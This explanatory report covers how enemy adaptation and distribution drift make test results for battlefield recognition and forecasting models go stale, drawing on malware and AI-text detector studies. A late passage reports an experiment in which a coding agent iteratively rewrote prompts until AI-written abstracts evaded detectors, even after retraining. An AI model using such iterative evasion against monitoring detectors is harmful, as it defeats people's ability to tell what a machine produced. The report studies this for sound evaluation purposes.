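Russian troops now routinely use motorcycles. *Уходовая часть* (Астрахань, 2026), a report for the Russian newspaper Izvestia, describes soldiers learning to ride them at the training ground of the 90th Guards Tank Division. They practise bringing up ammunition, evacuating the wounded and dashing to the front under drone attack. In October 2026 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had beaten off the year's largest motorcycle assault near Pokrovsk, according to Militarnyi's *155th Mechanized Brigade Repelled Largest Motorized Assault of Year Near Pokrovsk* (2026).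 Videos have also shown Russian troops in all-terrain buggies, vans and ordinary cars, but nobody seems to have published a count.

Many attackers now come on foot. The Polish think tank OSW, citing the General Staff, reported that small groups totalling about 200 soldiers got through gaps in the Ukrainian line near Pokrovsk in October 2025. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drone warfare, say they struck 13,468 Russian soldiers in September 2026, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). The November figure is about 39 times the number of armoured vehicles that Russia lost to all weapons that month.

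These counts rest on better evidence than the General Staff's estimates. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026), all Ukrainian drone units together reported 302,000 soldiers killed or wounded between January and 25 October 2026. The ministry says crews recorded every hit on video in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system, and Brave1 verified it. But a video exists only if a drone found the soldier. Molloy puts the drones' share of all targeting data at 86%, so the counts will usually leave out soldiers whom the drones don't find.

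### New classes and old ones that return

Reweighting fails completely for a kind of target that was not in the test. The clearest case is the ground robots Russia uses to carry supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports over 500 hits in August alone. A test set from 2023 would contain few or none of these robots, so the analyst would have no reliable detection rate to multiply by their share of targets.

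Even the number of Russian ground robots hit is uncertain. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The higher figure covers only eleven months, and losses in that time can't exceed losses over the whole war. The two tallies must therefore measure different things, perhaps hits in one case and destroyed robots in the other.

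Vivdych also reports Ukraine's claim that these losses force Russia to put soldiers and armour back into supply runs. If so, the mix changes in response to what Ukraine hits, as the paint on the trucks did. Tanks could return too. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 11, 2025* (2025) quotes an April 2025 statement that Russia was sending "almost none" of its new tanks to the front and was storing them for later. Deleting old tank pictures from a test set because tanks have become rare would therefore be a mistake. Without them, a model retrained mostly on motorcycles could get worse at recognising tanks without anyone noticing until the tanks came back.

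### How movement and hiding change the picture

The calculation so far assumes a fixed rate for each class. The rate rarely stays fixed, because soldiers who change vehicles usually also change how they move.

| Behaviour | What changes in the input |
|---|---|
| Motorcycles instead of armour | Smaller target, faster motion |
| Moving in fog | Less contrast, blurred edges |
| Moving at night | Timing, and heat images instead of colour |
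| Small scattered groups | Fewer targets per picture, none of the usual neighbours |
| Waiting under trees | Background, and only parts of the target visible |
| Thermal cloaks | Temperature contrast with the ground |

A drone camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view covers a strip 577 metres wide at a distance of 500 metres. A seven-metre tank then takes up about 16 pixels and a two-metre motorcycle about four. The drone has to come within 143 metres before the motorcycle looks as large as the tank did at 500. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and that the drones had trouble homing in on moving ones. Drones have improved a great deal since then, but better software can't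 recover detail that the camera didn't record.

Dispersal can help the enemy even if each target is as easy to find as before. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of finding each motorcycle. If ten ride together, the chance that it misses all ten is about one in a thousand, and once it finds one, the drone's pilot will look for the others. If they ride alone on ten different tracks, on average five get through unseen. A test that scores single motorcycles gives 50% in both cases. The chance of missing a whole column is higher in practice, because fog or a row of trees could hide all ten at once, but dispersal still clearly lets more motorcycles through unseen.

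Thermal cameras record how much heat a surface gives off or reflects. On ground at 10°C, a soldier whose clothes have warmed to 18°C shows up as a bright figure. A cloak at 11°C removes most of that contrast. Some cloaks reflect the cold sky and look colder than the ground, so the soldier appears as a dark patch, and a model trained only on pictures of bright people may well ignore it. In summer, when the ground itself is at 18°C, the same soldier blends in without a cloak. A result from a thermal test in January may therefore not hold in July, even if the enemy has bought no cloaks.

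The defender's response can also change the model's input. Ukraine added thermal cameras after the attacks in fog, and a model built for colour images needs retraining and a new test before it can work with them.

### Shahed attacks

According to Zagorodnyuk, Russia has sent Shaheds in waves of hundreds since late 2022, and recently almost a thousand a night. It has also changed how they fly. *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) concludes that the new tactics mainly force Ukraine to use up costly air defences. Recognition models are at most a secondary target, but the tactics still change their inputs.

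Early Shaheds, for example, often flew low, but in 2025 many crossed the front at two to three kilometres, out of reach of machine guns. For a microphone directly below, a drone at 2,500 metres is about 28 decibels quieter than the same drone at 100 metres, which can easily make it quieter than road noise. Recordings of low drones are therefore a poor test of whether an acoustic network such as Zvook can detect high ones. In the image from a camera directly below, the higher drone appears 1/25 as wide. When an interceptor attacks from above, the background behind a low drone is fields and roofs, but behind a high one it may be cloud.

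Drones that take new routes appear against different backgrounds and arrive at different times. Zagorodnyuk also writes that Russia controlled some long-range drones through live video over Starlink satellites until Ukraine restricted this in February 2026. Software that predicts a drone's path from its heading works well if the drone follows a fixed route, but much less well if a pilot can turn it towards something of interest along the way.

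Russia also sends decoys, cheap drones that usually carry no warhead. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of real Shaheds and 30% of decoys as Shaheds. On a night with 640 Shaheds and 160 decoys, it labels 656 drones as Shaheds, and 93% of those are real. If Russia instead sends 400 of each, it labels 500 drones as Shaheds, and only 76% are real. The defenders would then waste almost a quarter of the interceptors they fired at drones labeled as Shaheds.

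### Models that forecast attacks

Some models predict what the enemy will do instead of recognising what it has. In October 2026 Ukraine and NATO presented one that forecasts Russian drone attacks near the front line (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks*). Model No. 13 uses past data, the weather and the current battlefield situation to predict when, where and how heavily Russia will use drones, and which types it will use (InternetUA, 2026, *Україна та НАТО створили дві ШІ-моделі для артилерії та прогнозування атак*).

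A change of routine harms a forecasting model more directly than it harms a detector. If a truck drives at night instead of by day, the correct label is still "truck", and a good thermal camera may still find it. For a forecaster, x is the weather and the record of past attacks, y is the next attack, and P(y | x) is the enemy's routine. If Russia attacks at dusk instead of before dawn, the same inputs have a different right answer, which is concept shift. Russia can cause it by issuing an order, without having to paint or build anything.

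A very simple forecaster shows how long the damage can last. It predicts the time of the next attack from the last 60 nights, and on 80% of those the attack came between two and four in the morning. If Russia then switches to dusk for good, the forecaster keeps rating the early morning as more likely until the 27th night of the new routine. If it used only the last ten nights, it would switch on the fifth, but its estimates would be much noisier, with a margin of about 25 percentage points instead of ten even when nothing had changed. Model No. 13 is surely more sophisticated and may pick up early signs, such as drone crews changing position, but any model that learns from the past has to balance adapting quickly against keeping its estimates stable.

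Very little is public about how anyone tested the model. According to the General Staff, the developers checked it on real datasets, then refined it and prepared it for integration into the army's systems (Алєксєєв, 2026, *Україна та НАТО розробили штучний інтелект для прогнозування атак дронів*). Neither this account nor InternetUA's gives an accuracy figure or the period the data covered. Because the check came before the refinements, its results apply to an earlier version of the model. If the developers picked their test nights at random from the whole record, the score is probably too high, as it was for the randomly divided drone recordings.

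Forecasts are easier to check than recognition. By the next morning the army knows roughly where and when the drones came, so it can score every forecast within a day and quickly see when the Russians have changed their routine. The scores can mislead, however. If Ukraine moves interceptors to the predicted area and the Russians notice and attack elsewhere, the forecast will count as wrong even though it may have protected the area.

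Russia knows that the tool exists. Коммерсантъ's *Атаки российских дронов на Украину спрогнозируют с помощью ИИ* (2026) reported it in Moscow on 14 October. NATO has treated such publicity as useful. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes a related model of Russian force movements, which Talia Beech first developed to study endangered birds. It describes the model's effect as partly "a cognitive signal to Russian forces" that NATO and Ukraine can monitor and understand them. Beech says that "the science stayed the same" when the model was applied to soldiers. The mathematics may well carry over, but birds don't change their migration in response to a published model, as soldiers might. If the Russians began to vary their movements because of the signal, the model's past data would become a worse guide to future movements.

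Russia may also be able to vary its attacks more often. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters in April 2026 that Russia's growing use of AI could greatly reduce the time it needs to plan each drone and missile strike on cities (Military Times, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). If planning a raid took an hour instead of days, staff could draw new routes every night and would be less likely to reuse last week's.

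### Civilian vehicles with soldiers inside

Soldiers in ordinary cars cause the same concept shift as soldiers in white vans. Under the laws of war, a civilian car can become a lawful target through military use, but an identical car carrying only a family is not a lawful target. Engineers who update a model to find the soldiers' cars can improve its detection rate while making it far more dangerous to civilians.

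Suppose 100 army trucks, 100 ordinary cars carrying soldiers and 800 carrying civilians use a road in occupied territory. The old model flags 90 of the trucks, two of the soldiers' cars and 16 of the civilians' cars. It finds 46% of the military vehicles, and 85% of its flags are correct. After the update, it still flags 90 trucks, but it also flags 60 of the soldiers' cars and 200 of the civilians'. Its detection rate rises to 75%, which would look like a great success in a report that gave only this figure. But the number of civilian cars it wrongly flags rises from 16 to 200, and only 43% of its flags are correct.

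These numbers assume a favorable case for the updated model. It flags 60% of the soldiers' cars and 25% of the civilians', so it must be using some cue that separates them, perhaps a jamming antenna on the roof. If the cars looked alike, it would flag 60% of both, including 480 civilian cars. The best available cue might also be closeness to the front, in which case the model would make most of its mistakes on the people who still live there.

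Ukraine says its safeguard is that the operator decides, and Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at the defence ministry, repeats this in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. This helps a lot if the operator can see who is in the car. But even an operator who rejects 95% of the wrongful flags would let ten through after the update, compared with about one before. An operator who has watched soldiers climb out of similar cars all week may well reject a smaller share.

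As with decoys, such mistakes can get into the labels. If a drone hits a car and nobody learns who was inside, whoever labels the video may record it as a military vehicle. The footage may then end up in the next training set, where it teaches the model to flag more such cars. No public figures show how often this happens, if it happens at all. The General Staff's count of 13,749 vehicles for November doesn't show it either, because it isn't broken down by who was using them.

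## How long a test result stays valid

The validity period of a test result is how long it stays within a stated margin of the model's current performance. It depends on the margin, how fast the enemy changes and how much those changes lower the model's performance. Armies don't publish these figures for fielded models, so the truck numbers in the calculations below are invented for illustration. The numbers for malware and AI-written text come from measurements.

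### One new variant

Suppose a model finds a share a of the enemy trucks that have the old look and a share b of those that have a new one. If s(t) is the variant share t weeks after the new look appears, the overall detection rate is

R(t) = (1 − s(t))a + s(t)b

With a = 0.90 for green trucks and b = 0.40 for striped ones, every ten points of variant share cost five points of detection. If the army can accept a drop of ten points, to 0.80, the result holds until a fifth of the trucks have stripes. That takes four weeks if the variant share rises by five points a week. More generally, if the share rises by g a week and the army accepts a drop of e, the result stays valid for

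T = e / (g(a − b))

weeks. A model that found 70% of striped trucks would keep its result for ten weeks, and one that found only 10% would keep it for two and a half. Testers can't measure b on enemy trucks that nobody has painted yet, but they can estimate it with the kind of what-if test that Biggio and colleagues propose, for instance by painting a few trucks of their own.

The four weeks start when the first striped truck appears, regardless of when the test took place. A year-old result could still be valid if the enemy has changed nothing since. But if 10% of the trucks already have stripes, a result from yesterday based only on pictures of green trucks will stay valid for two more weeks.

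New looks may not spread at a steady pace. If the variant share starts at 1% and doubles every week, it passes 20% after about 4.3 weeks, so the validity period is almost the same as under steady growth. But the detection rate is 86% after three weeks and then falls to 58% by week six, when steady growth would have left it at 75%. An army that checked after three weeks would see little reason to hurry. If a software change reached every radar in a few days, the result could go from valid to useless between two weekly checks.

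### The general bound

The formula for R(t) works only if someone knows what the new variant is. A more general bound needs only the total variation distance, which measures how far the whole distribution of inputs has moved since the test. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same set of inputs. If no truck had stripes during the test and 20% have them now, the distance is 0.20, provided nothing else has changed.

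Let the loss be 1 when the model misses a truck and 0 when it finds it. The average loss, or risk, is then the share of trucks it misses. For any loss between 0 and 1, the risk under the test distribution P and the risk under the current distribution Q satisfy

|risk under P − risk under Q| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The risk can rise by at most TV(P, Q), because moving from P to Q shifts at most that much probability onto other inputs. In the worst case, the model was right on all the inputs that lost probability and is wrong on all those that gained it, so the risk rises by the full distance.

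If the distribution moves by at most D a week (the drift rate), a test result stays accurate to within a margin e for at least e/D weeks. In the truck example D is 0.05, so the result is guaranteed to stay accurate to within ten points for two weeks. It actually did so for four weeks, because the model missed some green trucks and still found some striped ones.

The bound can be much looser than that. If the enemy gave every truck a new registration number, the distance would be 1, the largest possible, but a model that can't read number plates from the air would find as many trucks as before. In *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) likewise object that the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, can be very large even when learning is easy, and that it ignores the loss and the models under consideration. They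 add that nobody can estimate it accurately and efficiently from a limited sample. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) helps to explain why. The error in estimating a distribution over k kinds of input from r examples is roughly proportional to √(k/r), so for the same error, 16 combinations of cage, shell, nets and spikes require about eight times as many examples as the two answers to a yes-or-no question. There are vastly more possible photographs, so estimating their distribution would require far more examples.

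Mohri and Muñoz Medina use a different distance, the discrepancy, which is the largest change in risk for any model in a given class. New number plates hardly affect it if none of the models can read them. One version needs no labels, because it measures how much the disagreement between pairs of models changes from the old images to the new ones. This version would suit an army with a lot of unlabelled drone video, but it would be zero when the white vans start carrying soldiers, because the images are the same as before.

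Brown and colleagues recommend plotting a model's error against the distance between the original data and each shifted dataset. They prefer a model whose error rises slowly to one that starts slightly better but fails quickly. The distance at which a model becomes unacceptable, divided by the drift rate, gives the time its test result stays valid. Suppose one model starts at 90% accuracy and falls to 80% at a distance of 0.20, while another starts at 86% and falls to 80% at 0.30. With a drift rate of 0.05 per week, the first stays above 80% for four weeks and the second for six.

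The choice of distance measure matters here. Brown and colleagues mention the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is common, but in its usual form it becomes infinite if the new data include anything that had zero probability in the old data, such as a single striped truck.

### Fresh data against plentiful data

An army that keeps testing its model has to decide how far back to go for test data. Recent examples are scarce, and old ones describe an enemy that has since changed. With m labelled examples a week, a drift rate D and w weeks of data pooled together, the error of the estimated detection rate is about

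0.5/√(mw) + D(w − 1)/2

The 0.5/√(mw) is the typical error from chance for a rate near 50%, where chance matters most. The other part is the error from drift. The newest examples are current, the oldest are w − 1 weeks out of date, and the average is halfway between. This assumes the worst case, in which the detection rate moves by the full D every week in the same direction. For m = 100 and D = 0.01, the errors are:

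| Weeks pooled | Error from chance | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 12 | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.069 |

Twelve weeks of data give a worse estimate than one week, even though they contain twelve times as many examples. An analyst who calculated only the usual margin of error would think the opposite, because that margin includes error from chance but not from drift.

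The best window for pooling test results is (1/(2D√m))^(2/3) weeks, which is about three here. It would be one week if the drift rate D were 0.05, as with the stripes, and almost 14 weeks if D were 0.001.

Learning theorists have studied this trade-off since the early 1990s. In Bartlett's 1992 model, the joint distribution of inputs and labels drifts by at most Δ from one example to the next. Later work by Long and by Barve and Long, summarised by Mohri and Muñoz Medina, shows that a learner can keep the error added by drift to about (dΔ)^(1/3), where d measures how flexible the class of models is. It also shows that no method can do better in general. More data doesn't push the error below this floor, although it would if the distribution stayed fixed. Because of the cube root, drift has to become eight times slower to halve the error.

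In this theory, the best window for training grows with the cube root of d. It should therefore be longer than the window for testing one finished model, which requires estimating only a single rate. It may be right for an engineer to train a model on a year of pictures and for a tester to use only the last three weeks.

All these results require knowing the drift rate in advance, and an army at war doesn't know it. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give an algorithm that doesn't need the drift rate. It starts with the newest example and keeps doubling the window of recent examples. It stops when the results from the longer and shorter windows differ by more than chance would explain. They prove that this does nearly as well as if the drift had been known, up to a constant factor.

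*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies a similar idea to testing. Suppose a model found 72 of 100 trucks last week and 264 of 300 over the three weeks before. Pooling all four weeks gives 84%. But the fall from 88% to 72% is more than three times the typical error from chance, so the enemy has probably changed since the earlier weeks, and 72% is the better estimate. If last week's figure had been 85%, the difference could easily have been due to chance, and pooling would have been sensible. A newer method, in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025), doesn't need an explicit window of past data.

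The guarantees hold only up to constant factors, which can be large when there are a few dozen targets. These methods also cannot detect a change that came after the most recent labelled data.

There is good evidence from outside war that recent results predict future ones better than long-term averages do. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, scored 19 language models on 12 collections of dated questions, such as legal citations and patent classes. Predicting the next year's score from the latest year's alone gave errors about a third smaller than using the average of all earlier years. With monthly scores, the errors were about a fifth smaller, and methods that also used earlier months did better than using the latest month alone. This fits the trade-off between recent data and more data, since a single month has fewer questions and more noise.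 On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the prediction used a score from 12 months earlier instead of one month earlier.

The models did not change in these tests, and nobody was trying to defeat them. Scores did not always fall. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on citations in newer scientific papers but better on questions about more recent news. An old test result can therefore be too low or too high, although an enemy who adapts will mostly make it too high.

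### The squeeze on sample size

To estimate a rate p to within e, at 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/e²

independent targets. For a rate near 0.80 and a margin of five points, that is 246. If the army can confirm 60 targets a week, collecting them takes about four weeks, which is as long as the result stayed valid in the first example.

The result would be out of date by the time the test ended. Over those four weeks the true detection rate falls from 90% to just under 80%, so the measured rate is about 85%, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. The army would be fairly confident that the rate was between 80% and 89%, but by then it would be slightly below that range and still falling by 2.5 points a week.

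Testing takes even longer if the targets aren't independent. Six trucks in one convoy share the same weather, road and camera angle, so a model that misses one is more likely to miss the others. If the correlation between the model's results on trucks in the same convoy is 0.2, a convoy of six provides only as much information as three independent trucks. The tester then needs about 490 trucks, or eight weeks.

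Accepting a margin of error of ten percentage points cuts the number of independent targets needed to 62, about one week's supply. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not a drop from 90% to 85%.

Testers can do better by measuring the parts of R(t) separately. An old test on 1,000 green trucks gives a to within about two points. Testing only 93 striped trucks gives b to within ten points, and an error of ten points in b changes the overall rate by two points when a fifth of the trucks have stripes. Checking 246 trucks for stripes gives the share of trucks with stripes to within five points, which changes the overall rate by up to 2.5 points. Together these errors come to about 3.5 points, less than the five-point error from waiting four weeks.

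The count is quick because nobody has to check whether the model found each truck. But it can't be based on the model's own detections, which leave out too many striped trucks. The count also fails if the enemy has made a change that nobody has noticed, because the formula has no term for that change.

### Time-ordered tests

In a time-ordered test, every test example is later than every training example. A random split puts earlier and later examples in both sets. Suppose an army has ten weeks of pictures, and striped trucks first appear in week six. If engineers split the pictures at random, both sets will contain striped trucks, so the model will learn from some before it is tested on the rest. A model trained in week five would not have seen any. The random split therefore measures how well the model recognises stripes after training on them, but at the front the model will face changes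 that appear after its training ends.

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from software that detects malicious Android apps. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 for *TESSERACT*, about 10% of them malicious. They tested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, dividing the training and test data in four ways. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate and the share of flagged apps that are malicious into one number from 0 to 1.

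| Division of the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test on apps older than the training data | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split into training and test data usually puts at least one member of each family in the training data, but in real use some families are new. When the malicious and harmless apps come from different periods, a classifier can score well partly by recognising how old an app is. Similarly, if an army used pictures of tanks from 2022 and pictures of empty fields from 2026, its model might learn to tell the cameras apart.

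Cross-validation also trains on more apps and on all three years, which may explain part of the gap between the random and time-ordered scores. But the direction of the effect is clear. Pendlebury and colleagues include their own earlier work among the studies that made the mistake.

A time-ordered test can still mislead if the mix of classes is unrealistic. When 90% of the apps in both training and test were malicious, the two classifiers scored 0.94 and 0.96 in the time-ordered test. A program that flagged every app as malicious would have scored 0.95.

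*DRMD* (2025), a later paper on malware detection, summarises the rules for a sound test: training data must come before test data, all test data must come from the same period, and malware must be as common in the test as in real use. It also gives a measure that Pendlebury and colleagues introduced, the area under time. For performance P in N successive periods, this is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [P(k + 1) + P(k)]/2, with k running from 1 to N − 1

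The truck model's rate falls from 90% to 80% over four weeks, and its area under time is 85%. A model that stayed at 85% throughout would get the same score but would be five points better by the end. Testers therefore need the weekly figures to know how long a result lasts.

The result from a single time-ordered split may also be due to luck. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained classifiers on one year of Android apps and tested them on the next, for each pair of years from 2014 to 2018. On one dataset, a classifier called MalScan scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83, while DREBIN scored 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. A researcher who tested only on the last pair would have chosen MalScan, though DREBIN scored higher on the other three. Chow and colleagues recommend moving the split forward through the data and reporting both the average score and how much the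 scores vary. An army could do the same with its archive, perhaps training on each month and testing on the next. The score from the worst month may be a better guide to planning than the average.

A difference in source can easily look like a change over time. When DREBIN, an Android malware detector, was trained on apps from Google's store, it scored 0.78 on other apps from that store but 0.27 on apps from other markets. The score rose to 0.90 when all the training malware came from other markets and all the harmless apps came from Google's store, but fell to 0.08 when the researchers swapped the sources. An army that compares an old test from one front with a new test from another could make the same mistake and attribute a difference caused by terrain to enemy adaptation.

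Such tests need dated data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show drift, however one splits it. The choice of date also matters. Chow and colleagues argue that the date an app reached the market describes what users face better than the date it was built, since old malware keeps circulating. For a drone's picture of a truck, the useful date is when the drone took it, which may be months before anyone added it to a database.

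Test results for malware detectors can go out of date slowly. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested Windows malware detectors on four successive periods between June 2023 and December 2024. EMBER, a classifier based on fixed features of each program, fell from a score of 0.948 to 0.905, and the paper's own method fell from 0.968 to 0.951. If a drop of 0.05 were acceptable, both results would have stayed valid for more than a year. But *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the 2018 study, warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

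Image detectors can lose accuracy without raising more false alarms. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) ran several detectors of AI-generated pictures on images from 2023 to 2025. Their detection rates fell by roughly 16 to 36% as the fakes changed, but their false alarm rate on real photos, which had not changed, stayed about the same. Stripes on army trucks would probably affect a target detector in the same way, so operators who judge a model by its false alarm rate may not notice that it is missing more targets.

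### Detectors of AI-written text

Some of the clearest measurements of sudden decay come from programs that detect AI-written text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. The versions, from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, were released between June 2023 and August 2026. For each new version, they trained a detector on text from the same company's earlier versions and set it to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts.

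For 18 of the 20 versions with predecessors, the detectors caught between 85% and nearly all of the rewrites. For the other two, detection fell to 26.6% with GPT-5, and from above 99% to 3.8% when Meta moved from its Llama models to Muse-Glimmer. A detector's age was a poor guide to its performance. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8. Nakajima and Mizuno conclude that a detector's users should ask which versions have appeared since its last test, rather than how much time has passed.

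They also measured how far apart the versions were in vocabulary, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1. The larger the distance between two versions, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the furthest from their predecessors. This is encouraging for testers, because they need only a sample of the new text to measure the distance. But there were only two collapses, so it is uncertain how well the distance would predict the next one.

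*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested deliberate attempts to evade AI-text detectors, which nobody in the earlier study was making. The researchers used a coding agent, Claude Code, to search for instructions that would make an AI rewrite abstracts so that they passed as human-written. The agent saw the detector's verdicts and kept revising the instructions until they worked. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, caught 96% of ordinary AI abstracts but only 27% of the evasive ones.

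Retraining the detector didn't stop the evasion. In each of three rounds, the researchers trained their own detector on all the evasive text from earlier rounds, and the agent then looked for new instructions to evade it. The agent needed more attempts in later rounds, but the detector still caught only 49% in the last one. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the evader moving second. A detector stays fixed between updates, so the evader has time to adapt to it, and each update gives the evader a new fixed target.

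A new language model can also lower detection rates when nobody is trying to evade detection. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of its abstracts in the same researchers' tests. The rate rose substantially with an update about two months later, in May. Pangram's own test at the time gave 99.5% for GPT-5.4. Ren and colleagues can't explain the difference, but suggest that text length and the model's instructions may have mattered. Both figures may be right for the texts tested, so the 99.5% is of little use to anyone whose texts are different.

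Human writing changed much more slowly. A detector trained on abstracts from 2010 recognised 86% of human sentences from that year and 73% of those from 2020, an average loss of 1.3 percentage points a year.

Some detectors work well on new material. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether large general-purpose models could tell if texts were AI-written. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well on 200 stories from after their training data ended as on older fiction. In a set of 1,000 news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95.2% of the AI-written pieces and 1.8% of the human-written ones. However, the labels came from the detector Pangram, so any piece that both misclassified would not count as an error. The results are good evidence that new data alone needn't defeat a capable model, but they don't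 show how such a model would do against an evader who can test it repeatedly.

### Differences from war

Evasion should be slower and cruder in war than in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, because soldiers can't test a model as freely as the coding agent did. Evasive methods are also far easier to copy in software, since anyone can use a working set of instructions the same day.

Trucks can't change as freely as text can, because they still need wheels, a cab and room for a load. A better camera or a different sensor can therefore find something that paint doesn't hide. Ren and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI-written text will eventually become impossible to tell from human writing.

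Armies also have a harder time getting labelled test data. Researchers can generate as much AI-written text as they like and know for certain where it came from. Pendlebury and colleagues had more than 1,000 apps for most months of their malware study, but they ended their dataset at 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. An army has far fewer confirmed targets and can't wait a year for reliable labels.

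Much of the change in these fields also happens for reasons other than evasion. New malware families appear for many reasons, and companies release new language models to improve on the old ones, not to beat detectors. Similarly, soldiers put cages on tanks to stop drones, not to evade detection. The two months of poor detection after GPT-5.4 and the 18 months of slow decline in *AsmRAG* are not a sound basis for estimating how many weeks a military test result will stay valid. They are better evidence of how performance declines. Some detectors get worse gradually and others fail after a single change, so an army can't assume that a model that lost two points last month will lose two points this month.

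### What an old test set is still good for

Once stripes have spread, an old test set of green trucks still supplies the value of a needed to calculate the overall detection rate.

Testing on the old pictures is the simplest way to check that an update hasn't broken earlier abilities. Suppose engineers retrain the truck model and its detection rate rises from 40 to 85% on striped trucks but falls from 90 to 86% on green ones. If 20% of the trucks have stripes, the overall rate rises from 80 to about 86%. If only 5% do, it drops from 87.5 to just under 86%. The update improves the overall rate only if more than roughly 8% of the trucks have stripes, and a tester couldn't work this out without the pictures of green trucks.

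Such losses happen in practice. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of model versions from the same company. In 41 of them, a detector trained only on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites. Detectors trained only on the three latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4.

Keeping old versions in the training data prevented most of this, but a single detector trained on all 23 versions missed a third of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, the newest. Running 23 separate detectors together caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. An army that wants one model to recognise every past and present look of every vehicle can expect a similar trade-off. It could use an old test set to decide which abilities it can do without.

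Enemies also go back to old habits. If stripes make trucks easier for people to see, a unit may repaint them green, which makes the old test result more accurate again. Russia may bring back tanks it has kept in storage. Companies that work with Chow and colleagues confirmed that malware still circulates years after it first appeared, so a model retrained only on recent data might miss old malware.

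Some training methods allow for the return of old patterns. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, predict suicide risk from hospital records, where the pandemic and changes in diagnostic codes made older models less accurate. They treat the future as a mixture of past and present patterns, and choose the model that performs best under the worst plausible mixture. Their method performed better over later years than the alternatives they tried. The assumption suits an enemy who alternates between known kinds of camouflage, but it offers no protection against camouflage that isn't a mixture of earlier patterns, such as the first use of stripes on a truck.

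An old test set stays useful only if it remains unknown to the developers, who could otherwise tune the next version to it. Brown and colleagues suggest that the evaluator either run the finished model without handing over the pictures, or give the developers unlabelled pictures and score the answers they send back.

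## Collecting new data and retraining during a war

An army needs new labelled pictures to test and improve a model against the enemy's latest appearance, and it needs them before that appearance changes again. Whether it gets them in time depends on the retraining delay.

### From the first striped truck to an updated drone

Suppose the model on a Ukrainian drone finds 90% of green trucks but only 40% of striped ones, and a few Russian units have just painted stripes on their trucks. Someone has to notice the stripes and tell the people who maintain the model. Analysts then collect and label pictures of striped trucks, engineers train and test a new version, and drone units load it. The example times below are invented and add up to three weeks.

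| Step | Example | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | 4 days | None known |
| Collecting examples | 7 days | About a week, for the sound of a new drone |
| Cleaning and labelling | 4 days | None known |
| Training | 1 day | None known |
| Testing | 3 days | None known |
| Loading the update | 2 days | None known |

The one published time comes from Zvook, the microphone network. The US Air Force's goals for signal libraries cover only the later steps.

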